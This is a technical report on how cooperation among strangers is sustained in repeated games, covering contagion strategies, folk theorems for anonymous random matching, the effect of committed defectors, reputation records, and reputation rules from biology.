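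The seller always earns more from low quality, but the buyer does best to buy if the quality is high and refuse if it is low. In a single meeting, the only equilibrium is low quality and no sale.

Suppose that M sellers and M buyers meet at random each round and try to use contagion. They trade honestly until they see something else, after which sellers switch permanently to low quality and buyers to refusal. A buyer who receives low quality in round 1 must believe, like the first victim in the prisoner's dilemma, that all the other sellers are still honest. The chance of meeting the same seller in round 2 is 1/M, so buying again is worth (M − 1 − c)/M on average, while refusing is worth 0. With 100 sellers and c = 1, buying is worth 0.98.

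Refusing also turns an honest seller into a cheat, which leaves the buyer worse off in the future. The buyer therefore has no reason to punish, now or later, and a seller who foresees this has little reason to be honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, prove that this kind of contagion fails at every δ if there are more than two sellers and two buyers. The payoffs in their model give the buyer the same incentives as c = 1.

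With c = 1, a buyer would willingly refuse if more than half of the sellers were cheating. It is difficult to explain how a buyer who has met one cheat could reasonably conclude this.

### Delaying the punishment

Deb and González-Díaz solve this by having victims delay punishment. In a long opening phase, sellers supply high quality and buyers buy. In a shorter middle phase, sellers supply low quality and buyers still buy. Honest trade then resumes permanently. A buyer who receives low quality during the opening phase keeps buying until that phase ends, then refuses to buy. Anyone who meets a deviation after the opening phase switches to punishment immediately.

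A seller who cheats in round 1 cannot stop the victim from refusing to buy once the opening phase ends, so the seller may as well cheat every buyer until then. With 100 buyers and an opening phase of 1,000 rounds, the chance that a given buyer never meets this seller is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. A cheated buyer can therefore be confident that nearly all the other buyers have met the same seller and will start refusing at the same time. Honest trade will collapse whatever this buyer does, so the buyer gains nothing by continuing to buy.

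The middle phase handles the unlikely case in which a buyer receives junk in every round of the opening phase. This buyer would conclude that they had met the same seller each time and that no other buyer had noticed anything. They would still expect trade to collapse once the honest phase begins, because that seller will keep cheating. Each refusal during the middle phase saves the buyer c, and if the phase is long enough, those savings outweigh anything the buyer could gain by holding back.

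The construction requires anyone who meets cheating, however late, to be certain that it began with a seller in round 1. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief because it doesn't specify how rare mistakes in one round are relative to mistakes in another. Deb and González-Díaz assume that honest players' mistakes become vastly less likely as time passes. A buyer who first receives junk in round 5,000 therefore concludes that cheating has been spreading since the beginning and that most people have already switched. It is hard to see why traders in a real market would believe this.

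The result covers two-player games whose one-shot version has an equilibrium in which each side would strictly lose by changing its action. The game must also have a pair of actions at which one side would gain by deviating and the other would lose. The prisoner's dilemma and the product choice game both qualify. The second condition excludes games in which the two sides always want to deviate together or not at all.

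The result covers a more limited set of payoffs. Both sides must earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium, and the payoffs must be averages of outcomes in which either both sides play their equilibrium action or neither does. In the product choice game, the two sides must therefore earn the same amount, between 0 and 1. Players can get as close as they like to full honest trade. But the result doesn't cover a market in which sellers cheat a third of the time and buyers keep buying, even though buyers would still earn 1/3 per round with c = 1.

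In return, strategies that work for one value of δ also work for every higher value, and players can differ in patience as long as all of them are patient enough.

### The full folk theorem

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky removed most of these restrictions in the theorem mentioned at the end of the last section. The theorem holds the game and the population size N fixed. If a combination of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible and gives each player more than the others could hold them down to, then some sequential equilibrium yields it when δ is close enough to 1. The players need no records, conversation or public signal, and they don't have to be equally likely to meet everyone.

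The only condition on the game is full dimensionality, which means that each player's payoff can be varied independently of the others'. This fails, for example, if all players always earn the same amount, because then no punishment could hurt the cheat alone. The theorem also excludes payoffs on the edge of the feasible set, but players can get arbitrarily close to them.

Anonymity does restrict which payoffs are feasible, because players have to choose the same action whomever they meet and can't single out one person to defect against. In the group of four from earlier sections, with g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, suppose that three players could recognise the fourth. They could cooperate with each other and defect against the fourth, who would earn 0 while each of them earned 2/3. If they can't recognise anyone, they can hold the fourth player to 0 only by defecting against each other as well,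 and then they earn at most about 0.46 on average.

Anonymous strangers can, however, give one player special treatment. Suppose that under the plan, player 1 defects for many rounds while everyone else cooperates. Partners can't recognise player 1, but all players know their own number and what to do. In the group of four, player 1 earns 1.2 per round and the others about 0.63 each. Granting or withholding permission to defect can therefore reward or punish one player, whereas contagion eventually punishes everyone.

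Although players now expect some defection from player 1, they can detect an unauthorised second defector by how often they meet defection. In a population of ten, a cooperator meets player 1 about 100 times in 900 rounds, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120 times. If another player also defects throughout, the cooperator meets about 200 defections. Wolitzky uses this difference to explain how individual incentives can exist among anonymous players.

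### Reports without words

Players can tell from a count that someone has cheated, but not who. In the proof, they deal with this by pooling what they know. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) work out many of the details in *Supplement to "The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching"*.

The players stand in an imaginary circle, and each is responsible for rewarding or punishing the next. They divide time into long blocks, and in each block every player is in either a good or a bad state. The players signal their states to each other, then spend most of the block on actions that give higher payoffs to those whose predecessors are in the good state. Near the end, they report what they did and saw. Each player uses the reports to set their own odds of being in the good state in the next block.

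Together, the reports reveal what any one player did. Suppose Beth, Carl and Dina report on a round to establish what Evan did. Beth and Carl each played C and saw C, while Dina played C and saw D. None of the three played D, so Dina must have met Evan, who defected. This also works in larger groups and when several people defected, because two people who met give mirror-image reports, such as "played C, saw D" and "played D, saw C". Only the report from Evan's partner has no counterpart, and it shows what Evan played.

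Because the players can't talk, they send these reports through their actions. To send one binary digit, a player plays a signalling action for one stretch of rounds and a neutral action for another stretch of equal length. The order determines whether the digit is 0 or 1. Everyone else plays the neutral action throughout. If each stretch lasts 100 rounds in a population of ten, the chance that a given listener never meets the sender during a given stretch is about 1 in 130,000.

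Senders gain nothing by lying in their reports about Evan. The reports affect only Evan's reward, and he isn't one of the senders. The construction also compensates senders for any payoff they lose by sending one message rather than another. Evan might try to garble the messages, but if they fail to get through, his predecessor gives him the lowest reward.

This communication takes many rounds. If each of the ten players sends a report of just ten digits, the reports alone take 20,000 rounds, and the rest of the block has to be much longer for the communication to have little effect on average payoffs. Even if a block lasted only 20,000 rounds, δ would have to be about 0.999995 for players to give the next block 90% of the weight of this one. The theorem still holds because it fixes N before letting δ approach 1.

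### Kings and serfs

Folk theorems cover unfair arrangements as well as fair ones. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007) gives an example with four players who meet at random and see everything that happens. Each partner gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets −3. One player, the king, always defects, and the other three, the serfs, always cooperate. If anyone departs from this pattern, everyone defects forever.

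The king earns 4 in every round. A serf loses 3 when meeting the king but gains 2 when meeting another serf, for an average of 1/3. A serf who meets the king would do better in that round by defecting, but would then lose all future cooperation with the other serfs. Obedience is therefore worthwhile if

−3(1 − δ) + δ/3 ≥ 0,

which means δ ≥ 9/10.

A king with only one serf could earn much less, at most 2.8 on average, because the serf would go along only if the king cooperated more than three-fifths of the time. The larger community can sustain more inequality because its serfs also stand to lose the benefits of cooperating with each other. Dal Bó's players can see everyone's behaviour, but the anonymous folk theorem implies that very patient strangers could sustain payoffs arbitrarily close to theirs. The king defects against everyone and the serfs cooperate with everyone, so nobody has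 to recognise a partner.

Dal Bó also asks whether such a society could punish only the offender. If the loyal serfs defected against a disobedient serf and otherwise behaved as before, each would average −1/3 per round and might prefer to become an offender too. In his solution, the offender cooperates while others defect, in effect asking for forgiveness. Punishers then earn 4 from the offender, which makes punishing worthwhile. But they have to know whom to punish, which anonymous players cannot.

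People can supply some of that information by introducing themselves. In Deb's *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (2020), players announce a name before each transaction. Nobody can check the name, but sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation. Deb's 2008 working paper of the same title states the result for any game between two communities and for all feasible payoffs that are acceptable to each player. Deb and González-Díaz explain that the strategies use the announcements to partly authenticate players' identities. The later theorem without communication shows that the names aren't strictly necessary.

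### Are these strategies too complicated to matter?

It is hard to imagine a market of strangers following the plan of Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky. Without talking, the traders would have to agree on who has which number, when each block begins and what every sequence of actions means. Wolitzky acknowledges that readers may find the positive results for anonymous players "too good to be true".

Some of the complexity comes from requiring every action to be exactly optimal. Deb, González-Díaz and Renault (2016), in *Uniform folk theorems in repeated anonymous random matching games*, relax this requirement and assess payoffs by their long-run average. Their 2013 working paper describes a much simpler plan for two communities. Players divide time into blocks of increasing length and choose the actions that produce the target payoffs. Anyone who sees a deviation punishes until the end of the current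 block, then starts over. A player can still gain by cheating near the end of a block, but the gain is negligible when averaged over a long enough period.

The argument for the approximation is that people usually follow a social norm unless they can gain a lot by breaking it. The plan also recovers from mistakes and doesn't require players to know each other's discount factors. This weakens the complexity objection if people do ignore small gains. It doesn't explain how strangers would settle on the same target payoffs and block lengths.

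Still, the strategies don't have to be realistic for the theorem to show what is possible. In the product choice game, buyers who see only their own purchases can in principle discipline sellers, if the population is fixed, sufficiently patient and able to coordinate on a plan. Lack of information alone rules out only payoffs that require players to treat particular partners differently. If cooperation fails in other cases, limited patience, poor coordination or people who don't follow the plan must be part of the explanation.

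Wolitzky emphasises the last of these. In the population of ten, meeting 200 defections instead of 100 reveals a deviation only if everyone is sure that no second player was going to defect anyway. Sugaya and Wolitzky's anti-folk theorem removes that certainty by assuming that a few players may defect whatever the incentives.

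## How a few committed defectors undo anonymous cooperation

A committed defector is a player who defects in every round, whatever the incentives. This could be a swindler, someone who has misunderstood the arrangement, or someone who cannot deliver what they promise. One is enough to defeat the contagion strategy, even with resets. If each player independently has a 1% chance of being a committed defector, the chance that a group contains none is 37% for 100 players and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 players. Ellison recognised this weakness in his result, and thought it "fairly implausible" that everyone in a large population would be rational.

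Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no plan, even one more forgiving than contagion, can rescue cooperation in a large anonymous population with committed defectors. A more forgiving plan might be for a thousand people to expect about ten committed defectors and tolerate that many. For any fixed ε above 0, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0, the payoff from mutual defection, as N grows. This holds however patient the players are, and even if they see everything that happens in every match, as long as they can't tell whom they are facing when they choose.

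### Passing as a committed defector

Suppose a rational player, Rosa, ignores the plan and defects in every round. If ten of the other players are committed defectors, the population now behaves as it would if Rosa were an eleventh. The others can't tell the difference, so they respond as the plan prescribes for eleven committed defectors.

How much this hurts Rosa depends on how much difference one more defector makes, and she doesn't know how many there already are. In a population of 1,000, the number of committed defectors has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. By imitating one, Rosa shifts this distribution up by one. The largest resulting change in the probability of any event, called the total variation distance, is about 0.13. In a population of 100,000, the standard deviation is about 31 and the distance is only about 0.013. In general, the distance is roughly 1/√(2πNε(1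 − ε)).

Payoffs lie within a limited range, so a small shift in probabilities can't change an expected payoff by much. In a large population, Rosa can therefore earn almost as much by imitating the committed defectors as they earn in equilibrium.

Committed defectors earn more than rational players whenever rational players cooperate. Both meet much the same mix of partners, but a player earns g or ℓ less by cooperating than by defecting, depending on what the partner does. If rational players cooperated often, Rosa would gain by always defecting. In equilibrium she can't gain by changing her strategy, so rational players must hardly ever cooperate.

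Sugaya and Wolitzky turn this argument into a bound on the average payoff of rational players:

average payoff ≤ (1 + g)/min{g, ℓ} × total variation distance.

With g = ℓ = 1, as in Duffy and Ochs's laboratory game, the bound is about 0.25 for 1,000 players and 0.025 for 100,000. With g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, the bound is above 1 for 1,000 players, so it rules nothing out, but it is 0.15 for 100,000. The discount factor doesn't appear in the bound because Rosa compares her total payoffs from two complete plans. What committed defectors earn already includes any punishment for defecting, early or late.

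For example, suppose that under the tolerant plan a public alarm ends cooperation for good if there are more than ten defectors, and that players are very patient. With 1,000 players, g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, Rosa can expect about 0.58 per round if she follows the plan and 0.55 if she always defects. Her defection sets off the alarm only if exactly ten of the others are committed defectors. The chance of this is 13%, which is just enough to deter her.

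With 100,000 players and a limit of 1,000 defectors, a player gets about 0.50 by following the plan and 0.59 by defecting. Deterring her would require a limit of about 840 or lower. But with 1,000 committed defectors on average, the chance of having 840 or fewer is less than one in a million, so the players would almost never cooperate.

The plan has another flaw, even with 1,000 players. Patient players can estimate the number of defectors from how often they meet defection, and anyone who worked out that there were only five could safely defect too.

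### A known number of defectors, and random mistakes

Uncertainty about the number of committed defectors does more damage than the number itself. If everyone knew that exactly ten of the 1,000 players were committed, an eleventh defector would reveal that someone had broken the agreement. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but don't prove, that sufficiently patient players could then cooperate almost as if the ten weren't there. With ℓ = 0.1, a rational player would earn about 0.99 per round.

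Random mistakes are less harmful because their total becomes predictable over time. Suppose that 1,000 rational players each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds. In a single round, there are about ten defections, give or take three, so one more is hard to notice. Over 10,000 rounds, there are about 100,000, give or take 315. A player who defects in every round adds 9,900, so patient players can wait until the extra defections are obvious.

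Over 10,000 rounds, ten players who defect every round produce 100,000 defections, and thirteen produce 130,000. Players who wait can learn the number of defectors very accurately, but they still can't tell whether all thirteen are committed defectors or one is a rational player who could have been deterred.

### How much the theorem depends on its assumptions

Population size matters only because it makes the number of defectors less predictable. If ε falls as N grows, so that the expected number of defectors stays at ten, the total variation distance stays at about 0.13, even in a population of a million. If the expected number is one, the distance is about 0.37. With g = ℓ = 1, the bound is then 0.74, which allows substantial cooperation. Very patient players using contagion would earn about 0.37 on average, which is the probability that there are no committed defectors.

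Assuming that players are defectors independently of one another is convenient but not essential. Sugaya and Wolitzky need only smoothness, which means that adding one defector shifts the distribution of the number of defectors by a total variation distance that goes to zero as the population grows. Correlation can even strengthen the result. If ε is the same for everyone but could be anything between 0 and 2%, a population of 1,000 is about equally likely to have any number of defectors from a few up to fifteen or so. Adding one defector then shifts the distribution by only about 0.05. The theorem fails if players can predict the number of defectors too well. It also fails if they know the number is even, because a single imitator would make it odd, but it is hard to think of a real population like that.

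The assumption about who meets whom is more restrictive. The theorem allows some pairs to meet more often than others, but the square of the ratio of the highest to the lowest meeting probability must be less than 1 + g. With g = 0.2, the most frequent pairing can be only about 9.5% more likely than the least frequent, so the theorem doesn't apply to a town where people deal with their neighbours twice as often as with everyone else.

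Small groups can also avoid this breakdown, but they forgo the benefits of size. If those benefits grow in proportion to group size, Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that the best size for very patient players using contagion is about 1/ε, or 100 people when ε is 1%. Even at that size, cooperation survives in only 37% of groups. They suggest this as one reason people may trust only a small circle even when they are patient enough to cooperate more widely.

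### When players recognise their partners

In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) show that recognising people helps only if the community can keep defectors' payoffs below the population average. In a public goods game where committed players never contribute, for example, voluntary payments to contributors aren't enough to sustain contributions in a large population, but compulsory fines on non-contributors can be. In the prisoner's dilemma with recognisable partners, cooperation remains possible because the other players can defect against the committed defectors while cooperating among themselves.

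The simplest way to do this is for each victim to retaliate alone. Committed defectors barely affect pairwise retaliation, because each of them spoils only their own relationships. At a first meeting, a player gains g by defecting against a rational partner and saves ℓ by defecting against a committed one. The cost is the loss of future cooperation with a rational partner. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

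(1 − ε)g + εℓ ≤ (1 − ε) × δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

With ε = 1%, g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, the upper limit on (1 − δ)(N − 1)/δ is about 4.97, compared with 5 if there are no committed defectors. Pairwise retaliation therefore still works if (1 − δ)N is small.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *Communication and Community Enforcement* that community enforcement mostly fails when pairs meet too rarely to sustain cooperation on their own, which is when it is supposed to help. If each player is independently a committed defector with a fixed probability ε, average payoffs in every Nash equilibrium approach those of mutual defection as (1 − δ)N grows without limit. This result applies to players who recognise and remember their partners but communicate only through their actions. Gossip between partners can restore cooperation.

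The obstacle is the time it takes to keep track of everyone. Third parties now have to punish particular people, so they must learn something from experience about who has been defecting. In each round, a player sees only whether one partner cooperated or defected, so learning about a thousand people takes on the order of a thousand rounds.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that players gain little by combining information, even though a partner's action can depend on what several other people did earlier. If a player's experience consists of k yes-or-no facts, the average effect of any one person's type (rational or committed) on the probabilities of different experiences is at most about √(k/(Nε)) when ε is small.

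Majority voting shows where the square root comes from. If one yes-or-no signal depends on the votes of N people, each vote has about a 1/√N chance of being decisive. Splitting the people into k equal groups, each with its own signal, raises this chance to about √(k/N). For individual behaviour to have a noticeable effect, k must therefore be comparable to N, which takes a number of rounds proportional to N. If (1 − δ)N is large, players discount punishments that far in the future almost to nothing.

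The proof lets players see who meets whom throughout the population, which is more information than they would really have. But the theorem concerns a limit, and the bound in the proof is loose for populations of moderate size. With ε = 1% and g = ℓ = 1, rational players cooperate in at most a share 28/√((1 − δ)N) of their matches. At δ = 0.99, this share falls below 1 only when the population exceeds about 78,000, and below a tenth only when it exceeds about 8 million. Some cooperation is possible when (1 − δ)N is neither very small nor very large.

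This theorem also depends more on independence than the anonymous one does. If players' types are correlated, k observations can carry information about many more than k players. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that (1 − δ) must then be larger relative to N before their argument rules out cooperation, and that the argument fails if all types are perfectly correlated. The theorem also leaves open what happens if players make independent mistakes at a fixed rate instead of being committed to defecting.

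### Even a tiny share of committed players can matter

In the theorems above, a population has many committed defectors on average. Heller and Mohlin show in *Observations on Cooperation* that a vanishingly small share of committed players can also undermine cooperation. Their population is infinite, and each player sees a few of the current partner's past actions. The committed players can follow various strategies and don't have to be defectors.

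Suppose Alice sees that Bob has defected in the past. If some players are committed to defecting, Bob's record is evidence that he is at least slightly more likely to defect against her, whereas it might tell her nothing about his next move if everyone were rational. By defecting, Alice gains g if Bob cooperates and ℓ if he defects. If g is greater than ℓ, she gains less by defecting against Bob than against someone with a clean past. The harm to her reputation is the same in both cases, so she has more reason to cooperate with Bob.

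When g is greater than ℓ, a history of defection attracts cooperation, so a player who always defects does better than one who sometimes cooperates. Heller and Mohlin conclude that permanent defection is then the only equilibrium that survives. This rules out an alternative to contagion in which players are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to reward partners who have cooperated. Even slight evidence about what a partner will do next breaks the indifference and pushes players towards rewarding partners who have defected.

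If g is less than ℓ, players instead gain more by defecting against likely defectors than against likely cooperators, and cooperation can survive. The result for g greater than ℓ depends partly on the restriction that players respond only to what they see of their partner, not to the date or their own past. Without this restriction, Heller and Mohlin rule out full cooperation but not partial cooperation.

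### Punishing everyone at once

When players make mistakes, collective punishment works badly in large groups, even if everyone is rational. Suppose 1,000 players with g = 0.2 each defect by mistake in 1% of rounds, and all of them see the total number of defections. They agree to stop cooperating forever if the total in any round reaches some limit. If the limit is close to the average of ten mistaken defections per round, one player's defection has a fair chance of triggering the punishment, but mistakes alone would soon end cooperation. A much higher limit would prevent that, but then one defection would almost never trigger the punishment.

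If the players will accept losing a tenth of their payoff to false alarms, the limit has to be nearly thirty. One more defection then triggers the punishment so rarely that the threat deters cheating only if players care about more than 100,000 future rounds. With 10,000 players, they would have to care about more than 10⁵⁰ rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove in general that when all players' future payoffs rise and fall together, the patience required grows almost exponentially with the size of the group.

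Checking individuals is far more effective. If the group publicly checks a few randomly chosen players each round and punishes only those who defected, the required patience grows only slightly faster than N divided by the number checked. Wolitzky points out that the public information in such a scheme can grow with the population, as when a central rating system records something about every player.

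## Labels and records: what a stranger needs to know

Anonymous players can respond to cheating only by treating everyone worse. If new partners can see part of a player's past, they can punish only the cheater. Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with the member's conduct according to fixed rules.

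Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, explains that each label is the number of rounds of punishment a player still has to undergo. The label is 0 for a player who has followed the rules and rises if they break them. A partner who sees a positive number is supposed to punish the player, and gets a positive number too if they don't. Because the numbers count down to 0, the effects of a single mistake die out, which never happens under simple contagion.

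Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite proved a similar theorem in *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (1995), using what they called status levels. The punishments in their proof are permanent, so the proof does not hold if players make mistakes.

### Two labels are enough

A much simpler system is enough for the prisoner's dilemma. Every player starts out Good and stays Good until one of their matches ends with one player cooperating and the other defecting. After that, the player is Bad permanently. Two Good players cooperate with each other, and all other pairs defect.

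A Good player who cheats another gains g now but is Bad from then on, so every later partner defects. The cheat loses as much as in a fixed pair, and the condition for cooperating is therefore the same:

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The threshold doesn't depend on the population size N because a cheat's next partner sees the label. With g = 0.2, it is 1/6 for a thousand players or a million, whereas contagion required roughly 0.82 for a thousand and 0.91 for a million.

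Punishing is also in the punisher's interest, for every δ and ℓ. A Good player who meets a Bad one expects the partner to defect. Defecting in return yields 0 instead of −ℓ, and the Good player stays Good because both players defected. Under contagion, the first victim hesitated to retaliate because retaliating would turn a cooperator into a defector, but defecting against a Bad player does no further damage.

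In a finite population, Good players have slightly less reason to stay Good once others are Bad, since they have fewer people to cooperate with. Among a thousand players, one cheater makes almost no difference. Committed defectors are no longer a serious threat either, because each can exploit only one Good partner before everyone else sees the Bad label.

One flaw is that the victim becomes Bad too, because one player cooperated and the other defected. The community can avoid this by labelling players Bad only if they defected against someone who cooperated. Both calculations above still hold under that rule.

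### How long a Bad label should last

A permanent label works badly if honest players sometimes get one by mistake. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) studies records in an infinite population with errors and turnover. Each player survives to the next round with probability γ, and newcomers with blank records replace those who leave.

Suppose players stay for 1,000 rounds on average, and a Good player has a 1% chance per round of becoming Bad by mistake. If the Bad label is permanent, only about 9% of the population is Good at any time, and fewer than 1% of matches are between two Good players.

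Clark and colleagues instead let a Bad player become Good again after a set number of matches in which both sides defect. This number must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough that few players are Bad at any time. With g = 0.2, a single match is enough for long-lived players, since missing one round of cooperation lowers their payoff by about 1. About 1% of players are then Bad, and both players cooperate in about 98% of matches.

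Suitable punishments of this kind make cooperation nearly universal as lifetimes lengthen and errors become rare, for any g and ℓ. Because each person's punishment ends separately, the players don't need the public signal that Ellison's version of contagion with resets used to make everyone forgive at the same time.

### What goes into a record

A first-order record depends only on the player's own actions. A second-order record also depends on what partners did to the player. The two-label system above needs a second-order record, since defecting is acceptable against a defector but not against a cooperator. A record that also depends on the partner's record at the time is interdependent. Kandori's labels are interdependent because whether a player should have punished depends on the partner's label.

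Clark and colleagues give eBay and Amazon's marketplace as examples of first-order systems, because users learn nothing about how a trader's past partners behaved. On Airbnb, people can look up the feedback someone has left about others, which is a form of second-order information. First-order information is easier to collect. Someone who reports only on a partner's behaviour has no reason to lie, because the report doesn't affect their own record.

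Under second-order records, a Bad player who can move first can escape punishment by cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator would make the Good partner Bad, so a patient partner cooperates too. An interdependent record solves this, because its rule can excuse any defection against a Bad player. Clark and colleagues argue that simultaneous choice is still a reasonable model of many dealings, in which cooperation unfolds gradually and neither side fully sees the other's action before choosing.

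### Records of a player's own actions only

If records are first-order, a player's defection affects their future the same way whether their partner cooperated or defected. Let R be the present value of the future reward for playing C instead of D.

Against a partner who cooperates, defecting gains g now, so a player will cooperate only if R ≥ g. Against a partner who defects, cooperating costs ℓ now, so a player will defect only if R ≤ ℓ. A player who is to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors must satisfy both conditions, which is possible only if

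g ≤ ℓ.

The game with g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1 from earlier sections fails this test. Any reward large enough to stop players from cheating also makes them unwilling to punish, because an observer can't tell a justified defection from an unjustified one.

Clark and colleagues prove that if g ≥ ℓ, permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player strictly prefers the prescribed action. By symmetry, two players with identical records either both cooperate or both defect. If they cooperate, R must exceed g and therefore also ℓ, so players with this record cooperate with everyone. If they defect, R must be less than ℓ and therefore also less than g, so players with this record defect against everyone. Nobody's behaviour then depends on the partner's record, so a bad record has no consequences and players have no reason to cooperate.

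Whether g or ℓ is larger depends on the situation. In an exchange of gifts, where each person can give up something to provide the other with a larger benefit, g and ℓ are equal. For two firms choosing between a high and a low price, ℓ is larger. For firms choosing how much to produce, g is usually larger.

Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, considers players who see everything their partner has done but not what was done to the partner. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the results. In one equilibrium, two players cooperate if neither has ever defected, and otherwise both defect. This works when

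g/(1 + g) < δ < ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

The lower limit on δ deters cheating, and the upper limit keeps players willing to punish. Even a justified defection ruins the punisher's record, so a very patient player would accept the loss ℓ to keep a clean record. With g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.5, δ must lie between 1/6 and 1/3. More patient players can use Ellison's threading. At δ = 0.9, twelve threads reduce the effective discount factor to 0.28.

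Takahashi's other equilibrium works for any g and ℓ if players are patient enough. It makes players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever has happened. With g = 0.2, ℓ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, someone with a perfect record who defects once gains 0.2, but the next partner cooperates with probability 0.978 instead of 1. The player's expected payoff falls by about 0.022 per round from then on, a total discounted loss of 0.2, which equals the gain. Partners are willing to cooperate with the required probability because they are indifferent too.

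Heller and Mohlin's result from the last section rules out such equilibria when a few players are committed types. Celiktemur also notes that if some players defect by mistake, cooperation in these equilibria recovers when g is less than ℓ but gradually disappears when g is greater.

### How noise makes first-order records harder to use

With mistakes and turnover, g < ℓ isn't enough for cooperation. Clark and colleagues show that players can approach full cooperation when they are long-lived and errors are rare, provided that g < ℓ and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g². Otherwise, permanent defection is the only strict equilibrium in which no pair settles for mutual defection when both would be better off cooperating. With ℓ = 1.5, such an equilibrium can sustain cooperation at g = 0.9 but not at g = 1.1.

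Honest players damage their own records when they punish others. Suppose a share μ of players cooperate with each other and defect against the rest, who always defect. Mistakes ruin some records, so the second group always has members.

Consider a player with the best possible record. They meet a cooperator and earn 1 in a share μ of rounds. In the other rounds they defect, earn 0 and lose R in future payoff. Their average payoff is therefore at most μ − (1 − μ)R. This must be at least the population average, which is μ², the probability that two cooperators meet. Rearranging gives R ≤ μ. Deterring cheating requires R > g, so g < μ < 1.

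If g is 1 or more, cooperation is possible only if some players cooperate even with partners who are about to defect. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. In their construction, one more defection on a supercooperator's record would shut that player out for good, so supercooperators prefer to accept the loss ℓ. This slows the flow of players into permanent defection, leaving fewer defectors for everyone else to punish. But ℓ has to be large (above 3.75 when g = 1.5), because otherwise players with better records would also be unwilling to punish.

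The strategies that achieve full cooperation when g < 1 use threading, in which each player considers only every nth entry in a partner's record. A simpler rule is to stop cooperating with anyone who has more than a certain number of defections. In earlier work, Clark and colleagues found that this rule supports only partial cooperation, and only if g < ℓ/(1 + ℓ). With g = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.5, the share of cooperation is between a fifth and a third.

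### Refusing to deal

First-order records work much better if people can refuse to deal with a defector. Suppose either player can call off the match, leaving both with a payoff e between 0 and 1. Players call it off if either of them has ever defected, and otherwise cooperate.

Nobody wants to call off a match with a partner who is about to cooperate, since e is less than 1. The community therefore doesn't need to penalise refusals, and can count only defections against a player. A cheat gains g once and then earns e instead of 1 in every round, so the threat deters cheating when

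g ≤ (1 − e)δ/(1 − δ).

With g = 0.2 and e = 0.5, δ must be at least about 0.29, and ℓ is irrelevant. Clark and colleagues prove that this approach also works with turnover and rare errors. An eBay buyer who avoids a badly rated seller doesn't harm their own record, so the site doesn't need to track why anyone declined to buy.

Clark and colleagues relate this to a dispute about whether selfish motives can explain human cooperation. Some researchers argue that they can't, partly because observers struggle to tell deserved punishment from cheating. Others reply that people mostly avoid cheats instead of punishing them. The prisoner's dilemma results support the first group's claim about observers, but the problem largely disappears once people can walk away.

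### Reputation rules in biology

Biologists study the same problem under the name indirect reciprocity, in which people earn a good reputation by helping others and so receive help from third parties. The usual model is the donation game, in which a donor can give up some payoff to provide a recipient with a larger benefit. Observers then judge the donor Good or Bad. Biologists ask which strategies can spread and resist invasion by others, while economists usually ask which strategies are equilibria when players can choose any strategy.

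*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the rules by how much information observers take into account. The simplest is image scoring, under which donors are labeled Good for helping and Bad for refusing. It is a first-order rule, and because g = ℓ when two people exchange help, it lies exactly on the boundary found above, where R would have to equal g and people would be indifferent about whether to help anyone. Rules based on standing also take the recipient's reputation into account, so a donor can refuse a Bad recipient and still be labeled Good. Biologists call these rules second-order, but this report calls them interdependent because they depend on the recipient's record.

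Third-order rules also take the donor's existing reputation into account. A rule of this kind has to give a verdict in eight cases, since the donor may be Good or Bad, the recipient may be Good or Bad, and the donor may help or refuse. Eight rules, known as the "leading eight", are particularly successful at sustaining cooperation. They agree on five of the cases:

- A donor who helps a Good recipient is Good, whatever the donor's earlier reputation (two cases).
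- A donor who refuses a Good recipient is Bad, again whatever the earlier reputation (two cases).
- A Good donor who refuses a Bad recipient remains Good.

Either verdict is allowed in each of the other three cases, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Image scoring gets only the last verdict on the list wrong.

Wei and colleagues extend the analysis to groups of three, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The most robust rules require a Good player to contribute if both of the others are Good and to withhold if exactly one is Bad. These 128 rules sustain more than 90% of the payoff from full cooperation with errors in 2% of actions and judgements, even when the benefit of contributing is small.

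Under 12 of the 128 group rules, however, the share of Good reputations can get stuck near zero if too few people are Good at the start. A Bad player then has little chance to earn a Good reputation, because almost everyone else is Bad too. When people interact in pairs, the share settles at the same level wherever it began.

### When observers disagree

All these rules work best if everyone agrees on who is Good. Suppose instead that each of 100 observers keeps their own opinion of Bob, and Alice alone misreads something he did and considers him Bad. She then refuses to help him and believes she is justified. Any of the other 99 who see this judge her Bad, because they consider Bob Good. If some of them miss it, the observers will disagree about Alice too, and later about the people who refuse to help her. Under image scoring, disagreements don't multiply like this, because observers can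 judge Alice without knowing anything about Bob. But for the same reason, they also condemn everyone who refuses to help a real cheat.

Jindani proposes a way to judge players without a shared register of reputations. Each player meets several partners in every round, and observers compare how the player treated each partner with how most others treated that partner. A player who defected when most others cooperated, or cooperated when most others defected, has broken the norm. Observers don't have to trace anyone's history further back to tell whether a punishment was deserved. In Jindani's prisoner's dilemma example, they need to look back only one round.

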